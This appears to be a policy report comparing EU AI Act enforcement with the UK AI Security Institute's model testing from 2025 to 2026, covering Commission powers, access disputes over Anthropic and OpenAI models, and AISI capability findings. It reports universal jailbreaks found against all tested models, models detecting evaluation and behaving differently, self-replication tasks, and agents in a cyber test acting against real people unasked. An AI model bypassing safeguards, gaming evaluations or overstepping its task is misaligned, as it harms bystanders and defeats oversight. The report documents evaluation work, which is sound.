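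If the company deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its original safety case, it must reassess the model and update the Model Report before putting the new version on the market. For its most capable models, it also sends the AI Office an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

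The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much tighter. After learning that its model was involved, or that it probably was, a signatory has:

- two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or the model copying itself out
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

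These are calendar days, and indirect involvement counts. A first report can leave out what the company does not yet know. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It sends a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

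The Code says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, presumably because companies would otherwise let their lawyers decide how much to disclose. The commitment to report covers a model's whole life, including development, but there is a dispute over whether incidents during a company's own testing count.

### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to compel companies to act, and it has sources of information besides the companies themselves. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. The 60-member scientific panel can also raise an alert.

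| Power | What triggers it | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need to check compliance, or a justified request from the scientific panel | Fine, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |
| Evaluation with access to the model (Article 92) | Insufficient information to judge compliance, or a need to investigate systemic risk | Fine |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | A breach of the general duties, or serious concern after an evaluation | Fine |
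| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | Fine |
| Interim measures | An urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach | Not listed separately among the grounds for fines |

A request for information is the easiest of these to use. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for any information it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. It must state the purpose, set a deadline and warn the company about fines.

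Article 92 requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, and the office can hold a structured dialogue with the company before it asks for access.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lists what the European Commission's access to a model may include: the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can demand all the access the company's own employees have, and it can make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. AISI has to negotiate for this kind of access and has asked companies for similar guarantees on logging. The Commission therefore has more legal power to examine a model than AISI does, but it is unlikely to use that power before release because the steps leading up to an evaluation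 take time.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the testing. When judging their independence, it has to consider any contracts they had with the company over at least the previous 12 months. This may cause a problem, because a firm that tested the model for the company under the Code would probably have had such a contract, and both kinds of testing need the same small group of specialists.

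Article 93 lets the Commission take corrective measures, including requiring a provider to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which makes companies from outside the EU appoint a representative there. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. For those, the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also fine a breach of Article 55 directly. These powers are probably enough in practice, though the Commission would find it harder to justify a quick order to repeat a poor risk assessment.

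The same article allows the Commission to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The only condition is the general requirement that the step be necessary and appropriate. A company can try to avoid this by offering to fix the problem during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

Interim measures are the closest the regime comes to a power to stop a launch. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act. The AI Office would have to know a lot about a model to find that evidence before release, and it receives much of its information on release day. The power is therefore more likely to matter for a model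 that is already on sale, or one released elsewhere that the company is about to bring to the EU.

It is also less clear what happens if a company ignores an interim order. Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act, mishandling a request for information, refusing a measure under Article 93, and denying access for an evaluation. Ignoring an interim order is not one of them, so the Commission would presumably fine the company for the underlying breach.

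All four grounds carry the same maximum fine, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amended text sets no lower maximum for refusing information or access. Christoph calculated that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

To impose a fine, the Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must send its preliminary findings to the company, which has at least 21 days to answer in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company can also ask to see the Commission's file, although business secrets stay protected. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, even a request for documents, restarts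 that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

### Signatories and non-signatories

A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under the Act as a signatory and faces the same maximum fines. But the Act requires that company to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and does not define what would be adequate.

The biggest practical difference between signatories and non-signatories is timing. A signatory sends documents on a schedule, while a non-signatory has no Model Report to deliver and no framework due before release. It must report incidents "without undue delay", but with no fixed number of days. Unless the AI Office has asked for more, on release day it may know little about a non-signatory's new model beyond the notification. The Act also does not explicitly require outside evaluators, although the Commission could decide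 that a company's own tests are not enough.

The Commission can make up for this by asking questions, and it has said that companies that don't sign the Code should expect more of them. A company with good documentation and confident lawyers may accept this in return for keeping control over its own procedures. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

Signing the Code does not make a company safe from enforcement. The Code itself says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Under the Act, regulators presume compliance only for companies that follow harmonised standards (formal European technical standards). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the Code's effect when it says that signatories get a "presumption of conformity". Signatories can rely on the Code to argue that they comply only until a harmonised standard is published.

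A company that breaks a commitment in the Code has not automatically broken the law. Article 101 allows fines for breaches of the Act, so submitting a Model Report a week late would not in itself justify a fine. It would, however, make it harder for the company to claim that it meets its duties by following the Code. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account, but Article 101 does not say whether they should make the fine smaller or larger. A company that kept most of its commitments would expect a smaller fine, while one that ignored them might reasonably expect a larger one.

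### Models released before August 2025

Companies were already selling many general-purpose models when the duties began on 2 August 2025, and Article 111 of the Act gives them until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply. Models released since the duties began must comply from the start.

It may not always be clear which side of the line a model falls on, because companies keep updating products under the same name. Under the Code, one model can have many versions, for instance with different tools or extra training. A company could argue that an updated 2025 model is still the old one, but that argument would weaken as the model became more capable.

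Older models can also reduce the scrutiny of newer ones. A model on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 can serve as a safe reference model without having gone through the Code's risk assessment, provided the company knows it well and has no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a new model is no more capable or dangerous than that one, the company can release it without an outside evaluation. The cut-off for the transition period is about three weeks later, so a model released in late July 2025 gets the transition period but cannot serve as a reference until it has passed a full assessment.

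Developers replace their flagship models every few months, so they may withdraw many of the older ones by August 2027. The Act's systemic-risk duties would then never apply to those models in practice.

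## Which models each side reached, and when

Whether the UK or the EU has reached more models depends on what counts as reaching one. Counting legal duties puts the EU far ahead, while counting tests puts the UK far ahead. The AI Act can apply to a model that no European official has ever used, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) can spend weeks testing a model that no British law obliges the developer to hand over.

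### Three grades of reach

It helps to separate three grades:

- covered: the law gives the developer duties because of this model
- documented: the developer has given officials a description of the model, including its risks and how it did in tests
- tested: government staff, or experts working for them, have run the model themselves to find out what it can do.

A model can meet any of these conditions without the others. For example, AISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 although no British law covered the model. The AI Act covers Meta's models on the EU market whether or not EU officials have tested them.

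| Grade | UK | EU | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | No models | Almost all leading models since August 2025 | EU |
| Documented | Whatever developers agree to share | Model Reports from signatories since August 2025 | Probably the EU |
| Tested after release | Several models, including Chinese ones | A few models since summer 2026 | UK |
| Tested before release | At least three models by April 2026, and more since | None confirmed | UK |

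The EU rules cover more models than UK testing does, but with two gaps. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The duties also may not apply at all to a model that a company keeps off the EU market, a gap that mattered a great deal in 2026.

The EU's lead on documents is harder to measure. Signatories of the Code of Practice must give the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, but outsiders can usually tell only that a report was due. AISI asks developers for their internal test results, but no company has to provide them. Still, whatever AISI obtained in 2024 and early 2025 was more than the AI Office could demand at the time.

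Reaching a model through documents also has limits. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that a safety report rests on decisions about what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Providers make these decisions by their own criteria and do not have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the decisions visible without telling companies how to make them. Her objection applies most strongly to companies outside the Code, since signatories at least have to explain their reasoning in the Model Report.

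The number of British tests is uncertain. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that AISI had tested at least 16 models by April 2026, three of them before public launch, which would make testing before release the exception. But ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described a September 2026 model as the first from Anthropic that AISI had not been able to test before release. Anthropic alone launched more than three models between late 2024 and April 2026, so if ITPro is right, the figure of three is too low. It may include only the tests that AISI has acknowledged publicly.

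Access to a model should count as a test only if it lets officials assess the model's dangers. Once a model is on sale, any official can buy a subscription and type in prompts, but the model will refuse the official's dangerous requests as it refuses everyone else's. A cybersecurity agency that uses a model to look for flaws in its own software learns something about the model's skill, but it has not assessed the model's dangers. Some of the EU's hands-on access is of that sort.

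### The main releases, model by model

The next table applies the grades to the main releases from late 2024 to December 2026. "Due" means that the Code obliges the developer to send a Model Report if the model is on the EU market and carries systemic risk, whether or not the AI Office has confirmed receiving one. "Unknown" leaves open whether anything happened. British ministers decline to say which models AISI tests, so some of the gaps in the AISI column are deliberate.

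| Model and release | AISI testing | EU duties | Model Report | EU hands-on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, October 2024) | Before release | From August 2027, if still on sale | Not due at release | None known |
| Other leading models, late 2024 to July 2025 | Some; unknown for each model | From August 2027, if still on sale | Not due at release | None known |
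| Leading models, August 2025 to March 2026 | Some; unknown for each model | Apply | Due from signatories | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026, selected partners) | Yes; results within days of the announcement | Disputed | Unknown | None by mid-May 2026; later unknown |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, spring 2026) | Yes, though an MP said AISI could not verify the final version | Apply | Due | OpenAI offered a cyber version in May |
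| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | Yes, though an MP said AISI had only interim results | Apply to Fable 5; unclear for Mythos 5 | Due for Fable 5; unclear for Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, from September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, mid-2026) | Yes, in July; unknown whether before release | Apply | Due | Unknown |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (Chinese open models, 2026) | Yes, apparently after release | Apply if on the EU market | Not due; developers have not signed | Unknown; ENISA does not name the Chinese models it tests |
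| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 1 September 2026, US partners) | No access at launch; later unknown | Unclear | Unknown | None at launch; later unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, early September 2026) | Before release | Apply | Due | About a week after launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI), 22 September 2026 | Reportedly withheld; later unknown | Apply | Due | Unknown |
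| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, autumn 2026) | Under way on 12 October | Apply if on the EU market | Due | Unknown |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta, autumn 2026) | Unknown | Apply if on the EU market | Not due; Meta has not signed | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November 2026) | Yes; results on 1 December | Apply | Due | Unknown |

Most of the entries about the EU follow from dates and signatures, so a lawyer could have filled in nearly all of them before the models existed. The entries about AISI depend on what a developer agreed to, so each needs its own evidence, which for many models is missing or disputed. EU officials can therefore state with some confidence which models the rules cover. British officials know in detail what happened with particular models but cannot promise that the same will happen with the next one.

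The Chinese models are a useful exception, because neither side needs the developer's permission to test them. The AI Security Institute has published results on two of them. Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı* reported that Juhan Lepassaar, executive director of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had confirmed tests of Chinese open-weight models on networks with no internet connection. ENISA did not say which models it had tested or how. The Turkish site suggests that the results could help prepare for enforcement under the AI Act, but that is its own interpretation.

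The usual ranking of the two regimes nearly disappears for these models. The EU formally has a duty covering any that reach its market, but both sides can test them and neither gets a report from the developer. Governments can also do least about these models, because they cannot recall files that people have already downloaded.

GPT-6 Astra gives the clearest comparison among the American models. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro in September 2026 that AISI had tested it before public release. Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reports in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* that ENISA got access about a week after launch. The EU was therefore behind the UK by about a week plus however long AISI had the model before release. The EU waited months for access to Anthropic's models that year.

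### Mythos: from the April announcement to the offers in May

Anthropic has released three models under the name Mythos. It announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, followed by Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Press reports sometimes confuse them. ITPro, for instance, gives April as the launch of Mythos 5. This is also why some reports say the EU waited three months for access, counting from the release of Mythos 5, while others say five, counting from the April announcement.

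Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale because it considered the model so good at finding security flaws that wide access could lead to more large-scale cyberattacks. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, so that defenders could find and fix flaws first. Another 40 organisations, which Anthropic did not name, received it too.

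AISI published its assessment on the Monday after the announcement. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that the institute had tested the model and already acted on the results. AISI's habit of preparing in advance may have helped it publish quickly, but it probably also had access to the model before the announcement.

Elsewhere in Europe, by contrast, only one of the eight national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, Germany's BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, according to The Decoder. The BSI had learned how the model worked from those talks but had not been able to run any tests. ENISA declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office was already in regular dialogue with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but would not say whether they had discussed Mythos or whether it had access to the model.

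It was unclear whether EU law covered Anthropic's Mythos at all. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. If it had, she said, binding obligations would apply. But the Commission also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market. If any of the 40 unnamed partner organisations used Mythos in the EU, it would also be harder for Anthropic to argue that the model was not on the market. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said only that it was examining the legal implications.

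Even a clear answer on whether the law covered Mythos Preview would not have given the Commission access to the model that spring. Its enforcement powers did not begin until August, so in April it could only request access. If the law did cover the model, Anthropic, as a signatory, would have owed the AI Office a Model Report. The EU would then have had more documentation than many governments, but no test results of its own.

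The Decoder blames Europe's lack of technical capacity, arguing that no European body could work with a frontier developer at the same technical level. It notes that Anthropic had signed the Code, so the company was not simply refusing to cooperate with Brussels. AISI had more than 100 technical staff, £100 million in public funding and established relationships with the companies. The AI Office had over 125 staff and a safety unit, but in autumn 2025 it was struggling to fill key posts. Its pay scales were rigid, and hiring took so long that candidates accepted other jobs. AISI can pay more than standard public-sector rates.

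This is a good but incomplete explanation of why AISI was among the first testers. Only a month later, OpenAI offered its newest cyber model to the same understaffed Commission. Anthropic eventually gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, whose technical capacity can't have changed much in the meantime. The developer's choice must therefore have mattered a good deal, as did the American government's.

In May, OpenAI offered the EU access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Regnier confirmed the offer at a press briefing and said the Commission had not yet decided who would receive access. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, he named three candidates: ENISA, the AI Office and DG Connect, the Commission department responsible for digital policy. When a journalist asked what precautions the Commission would take to stop the access falling into the wrong hands, he gave no details.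 AISI had spent two and a half years working out answers to such questions with the developers.

Regnier contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's. He said the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos but was not at a stage where it could speculate about access. Semafor reported on 13 May that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access to the model. "Denied" may be too strong, because it is unclear whether anyone formally requested access. Regnier avoided the question when a Bloomberg journalist asked whether the Commission had requested it. By both accounts, the Commission did not have the model.

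### How ENISA got Mythos 5

Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access in late May, after EU lobbying. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes the months of wrangling that followed over the type and extent of ENISA's access. Gouin-Peyrot dates an agreement in principle to June.

In the same month, the United States imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, a related model that Anthropic had released to the public. The restrictions effectively barred foreign users from both models. The US government later eased them, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from the restrictions and how much from the negotiations, which were already under way when the restrictions were imposed.

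On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. By then the Commission had had its enforcement powers for more than five weeks, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" for the access and did not mention an order. Gouin-Peyrot presents the access as an application of Article 55 of the AI Act, but the Commission's right of access comes from Article 92.

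The other press accounts agree with him. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, says Brussels had been negotiating for the model. Anthropic made its offer in May, two months before the Commission could have compelled anything. The prospect of the Commission gaining that power in August may have made Anthropic more willing to settle, but nobody involved has said so, and Anthropic declined to comment.

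The access also came late for pre-deployment testing. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that it came three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners. Anthropic had moved on to its next version, Mythos 5.1, nine days before Regnier's announcement, and the Commission acknowledged that ENISA would not have access to it.

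### What ENISA does with its access

ENISA and the AI Office are separate bodies, so the AI Office does not automatically learn the results when ENISA tests a model. ENISA's access would strengthen the EU's supervision if its results led the AI Office to question a developer's Model Report. Neither the Commission nor ENISA has described an arrangement for using ENISA's results this way for Mythos 5.

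ENISA had been working with American models for two months by then. According to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*, it obtained OpenAI's models in July, after months of requests, through Daybreak, a programme that gives selected partners access to models with hacking skills. ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cyber-response team, have since used advanced models to monitor the institutions' systems continuously.

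They also found four flaws in the code of an EU project. The most serious was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source tool for tracking security vulnerabilities. The program did not check whether an account-recovery link had already been used, so an attacker might have been able to reuse one to reset the password and take over the account. The flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and the developers have fixed it.

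This work is valuable but defensive. ENISA was using a model to examine software, whereas AISI's cyber tests examine the model itself, often with its safeguards switched off. The Commission describes ENISA's work on Mythos 5 as testing, which sounds closer to AISI's work, but the Commission has not published the terms. Nobody outside the negotiations can say whether ENISA can turn off the safeguards, whether it sees the model's reasoning or how long its access will last. ENISA and CERT-EU are still building their own test platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

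National authorities in the EU also have access to advanced American models. France and Germany have agreements with OpenAI similar to ENISA's. On 5 September, Poland's cyber-response team published six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system on MikroTik's routers, which it had found with the help of OpenAI's models and then checked on real systems. Counting only the EU's own institutions therefore underestimates how many European officials can use an advanced American model, though most of these officials are looking for weaknesses in software. France and Spain have set up bodies to evaluate or monitor AI, INESIA and AESIA, but neither body had publicly taken on AISI's role with the American developers when Mythos appeared.

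Martino Lena notes that Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the frontier labs. This would give the EU closer access than AISI has, because officials could watch a model during its development without having to wait for a copy. The proposal would need the labs' consent or a change in the law, and most of the labs are in the United States.

### Mythos 5.1 and the American request

In September 2026, the UK lost some of its access to models while the EU was gaining access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, with looser safeguards than a public model has, and AISI did not get access. The Financial Times first reported this, and Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, summarised the story on 9 September as a decision by Anthropic not to submit the model.

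AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access, and a letter that AISI published that month said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. So for about six weeks, neither the UK, with its voluntary agreements, nor the EU, with its law, could test Anthropic's most powerful model.

Anthropic's reason for holding the model back is less clear. The company said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. That suggests the government had a say, but Anthropic did not explain further, and Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no reason. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

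Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, citing unnamed sources. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until after a US review. A senior administration official said the aim was to secure American systems first. A British official anonymously confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

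Two anonymous confirmations from two governments are fairly strong evidence that Washington made some such request. There is much less evidence about when it was made and which models it affected. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Mythos 5.1 was more than three weeks old when the request became public, and nobody has published the date it was made.

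The administration official also told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems inconsistent with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release at the start of the same month. US officials may have finished their own tests of Astra by then, with AISI next in line. The policy may also have been newer or looser than the official suggested.

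The request was nominally for a delay, but AISI could miss the whole period before launch by waiting for another government to go first, because American developers often release a model soon after they finish it. In ITPro on 25 September, Kelly connected the request with three models released on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If AISI received them after their release, it was in much the same position as ENISA with GPT-6 Astra, testing a product that the public could already use.

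A pause in AISI's testing makes this period harder to interpret. During a cyber evaluation that AISI disclosed in August, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which their task did not call for. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its evaluation work only in the last days of September, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a model from that September has no cyber result, the developer may have withheld the model, or AISI may have stopped the relevant tests. The pause cannot explain the missing result for Mythos 5.1, because AISI said it had no access to that model.

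### What access followed the reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relied on that report, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. For Mythos 5.1, 41 days passed between its launch and Narayan's comments about access on 12 October, and the gap may have lasted longer.

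Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives talk. The Telegraph reported that Narayan's own lobbying also played a part. Neither account explains what, if anything, the US received in return, or whether the two governments wrote down any terms. American officials may still be testing the models first.

Narayan said on the record that AISI was now evaluating "the latest generation of models", and named one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The request to hold back that Politico described was addressed to OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google may have been free to share its model all along. Narayan did not say whether the other models came from those two companies.

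The evidence for OpenAI came seven weeks later. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, for a model that *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on a new simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers cannot turn those safeguards off, so OpenAI must have cooperated.

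AISI did not make clear whether it had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before the public release. Its results appeared two weeks after the system card, which is about how long a careful evaluation takes, so it could have received the model shortly before the launch or on launch day.

No one has yet publicly confirmed that AISI received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 after the reversal, or that it has tested Claude Opus 5.5. AISI plans to run its new cyber test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If these include one of Anthropic's newest models with its safeguards off, that would be the first public sign that AISI has regained the kind of access to the company's models it had in April.

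## What UK testing has produced

Most of what the AI Security Institute (AISI) learns from its tests never becomes public. According to its December 2025 post *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI spent its first two years sharing results mainly within government and with AI companies. It has published much more since, especially on hacking, so outsiders can now judge its findings about models fairly well. It is much harder to find out what developers changed because of those findings, or what ministers did with them.

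### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In 2024 AISI published a snapshot of its first tests and then, with its American counterpart, evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pooled two years of work on more than 30 models.

AISI normally gave each model every task ten times and averaged the success rates. In biology and chemistry, it also put the questions to people with PhDs or similar experience to compare models with experts.

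| Area | Earlier models | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone early in a security career | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved |
| Software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved |
| Open-ended biology questions | Worse than experts (2022) | Up to 60% better than experts |
| Advice on lab experiments that go wrong | Worse than experts (before mid-2024) | Almost 90% better than experts |
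| Simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% success |

The comparisons with experts are relative, so the differences look larger than they do in the raw scores. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions, which AISI had designed to be hard, so a model that does 60% better scores about 61%.

A model that answers exam questions well may still be little help to someone without training, so AISI asked people with no scientific background to write instructions for a laboratory procedure with a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, it would imply that a little over half of the model group did.

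AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of the plans written by models it tested were workable. It also reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more did better. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the keenest participants may have consulted the model more and might have done better anyway. The models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering), but they struggled to design a whole one.

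AISI's testers also attacked the models' safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse, for every system they tested. For one model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that opened up biological misuse requests. For another, released six months later, this took more than seven hours and a new technique. Safeguards outside biology improved more slowly, and some recent systems could still be broken with basic, publicly available attacks. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

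The 2025 results on whether models misbehave of their own accord were fairly reassuring. AISI checked more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming and found none, although a few models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. It had also seen no model try to copy itself without being told to.

The institute also surveyed 2,028 people in the UK and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. In its experiment on political issues, chatbots and internet searches improved people's knowledge by almost the same amount.

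The report's biggest weakness for outside readers is that AISI does not name the models or the companies. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can't find out which one had safeguards that testers broke in ten minutes. AISI may need to keep companies anonymous to get access, since they would probably be warier of a tester that ranked them in public, but anonymity also means the report puts little pressure on the company with the worst safeguards. AISI also withholds the details of its most dangerous tests, for the better reason that they could help someone cause harm.

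The figures probably understate what the models could do, because AISI often could not give a model extra training and did not always tailor its software tools to the model. When it spent two weeks improving the tools for one leading model, that model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

### Hacking tests of named models

In 2026 AISI's posts about particular models were mostly about hacking, and they give outsiders something more specific to examine. The main test is the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

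Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this simulated network attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a network that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the test gives little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

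By May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The newer version's results on Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement, since no model had completed that range before. They also show that a test of an early version can go out of date before the product's public release, even when the name stays the same.

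The hardest range so far is Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built its earlier ranges with a route for the attacker to find. It built Zero Energy without one, to see whether a model could find its own way through a network that specialists had tried to make secure. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

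| Model | Range | Attempts | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 10 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 10 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 10 | 6 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 completed | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 | 12 |
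| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Several | 0 |

A perfect score on Zero Energy does not mean that these models can break into any well-defended company. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so they skipped part of the attack. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff watching for intruders, and AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. The network was also small and ran entirely on local machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. The two older ranges were easier still because they had no defenders or defensive tools.

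The results also depend on the computing budget, which AISI measures in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens would presumably get further.

AISI compares models over time using a set of shorter tasks, each limited to 2.5 million tokens. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

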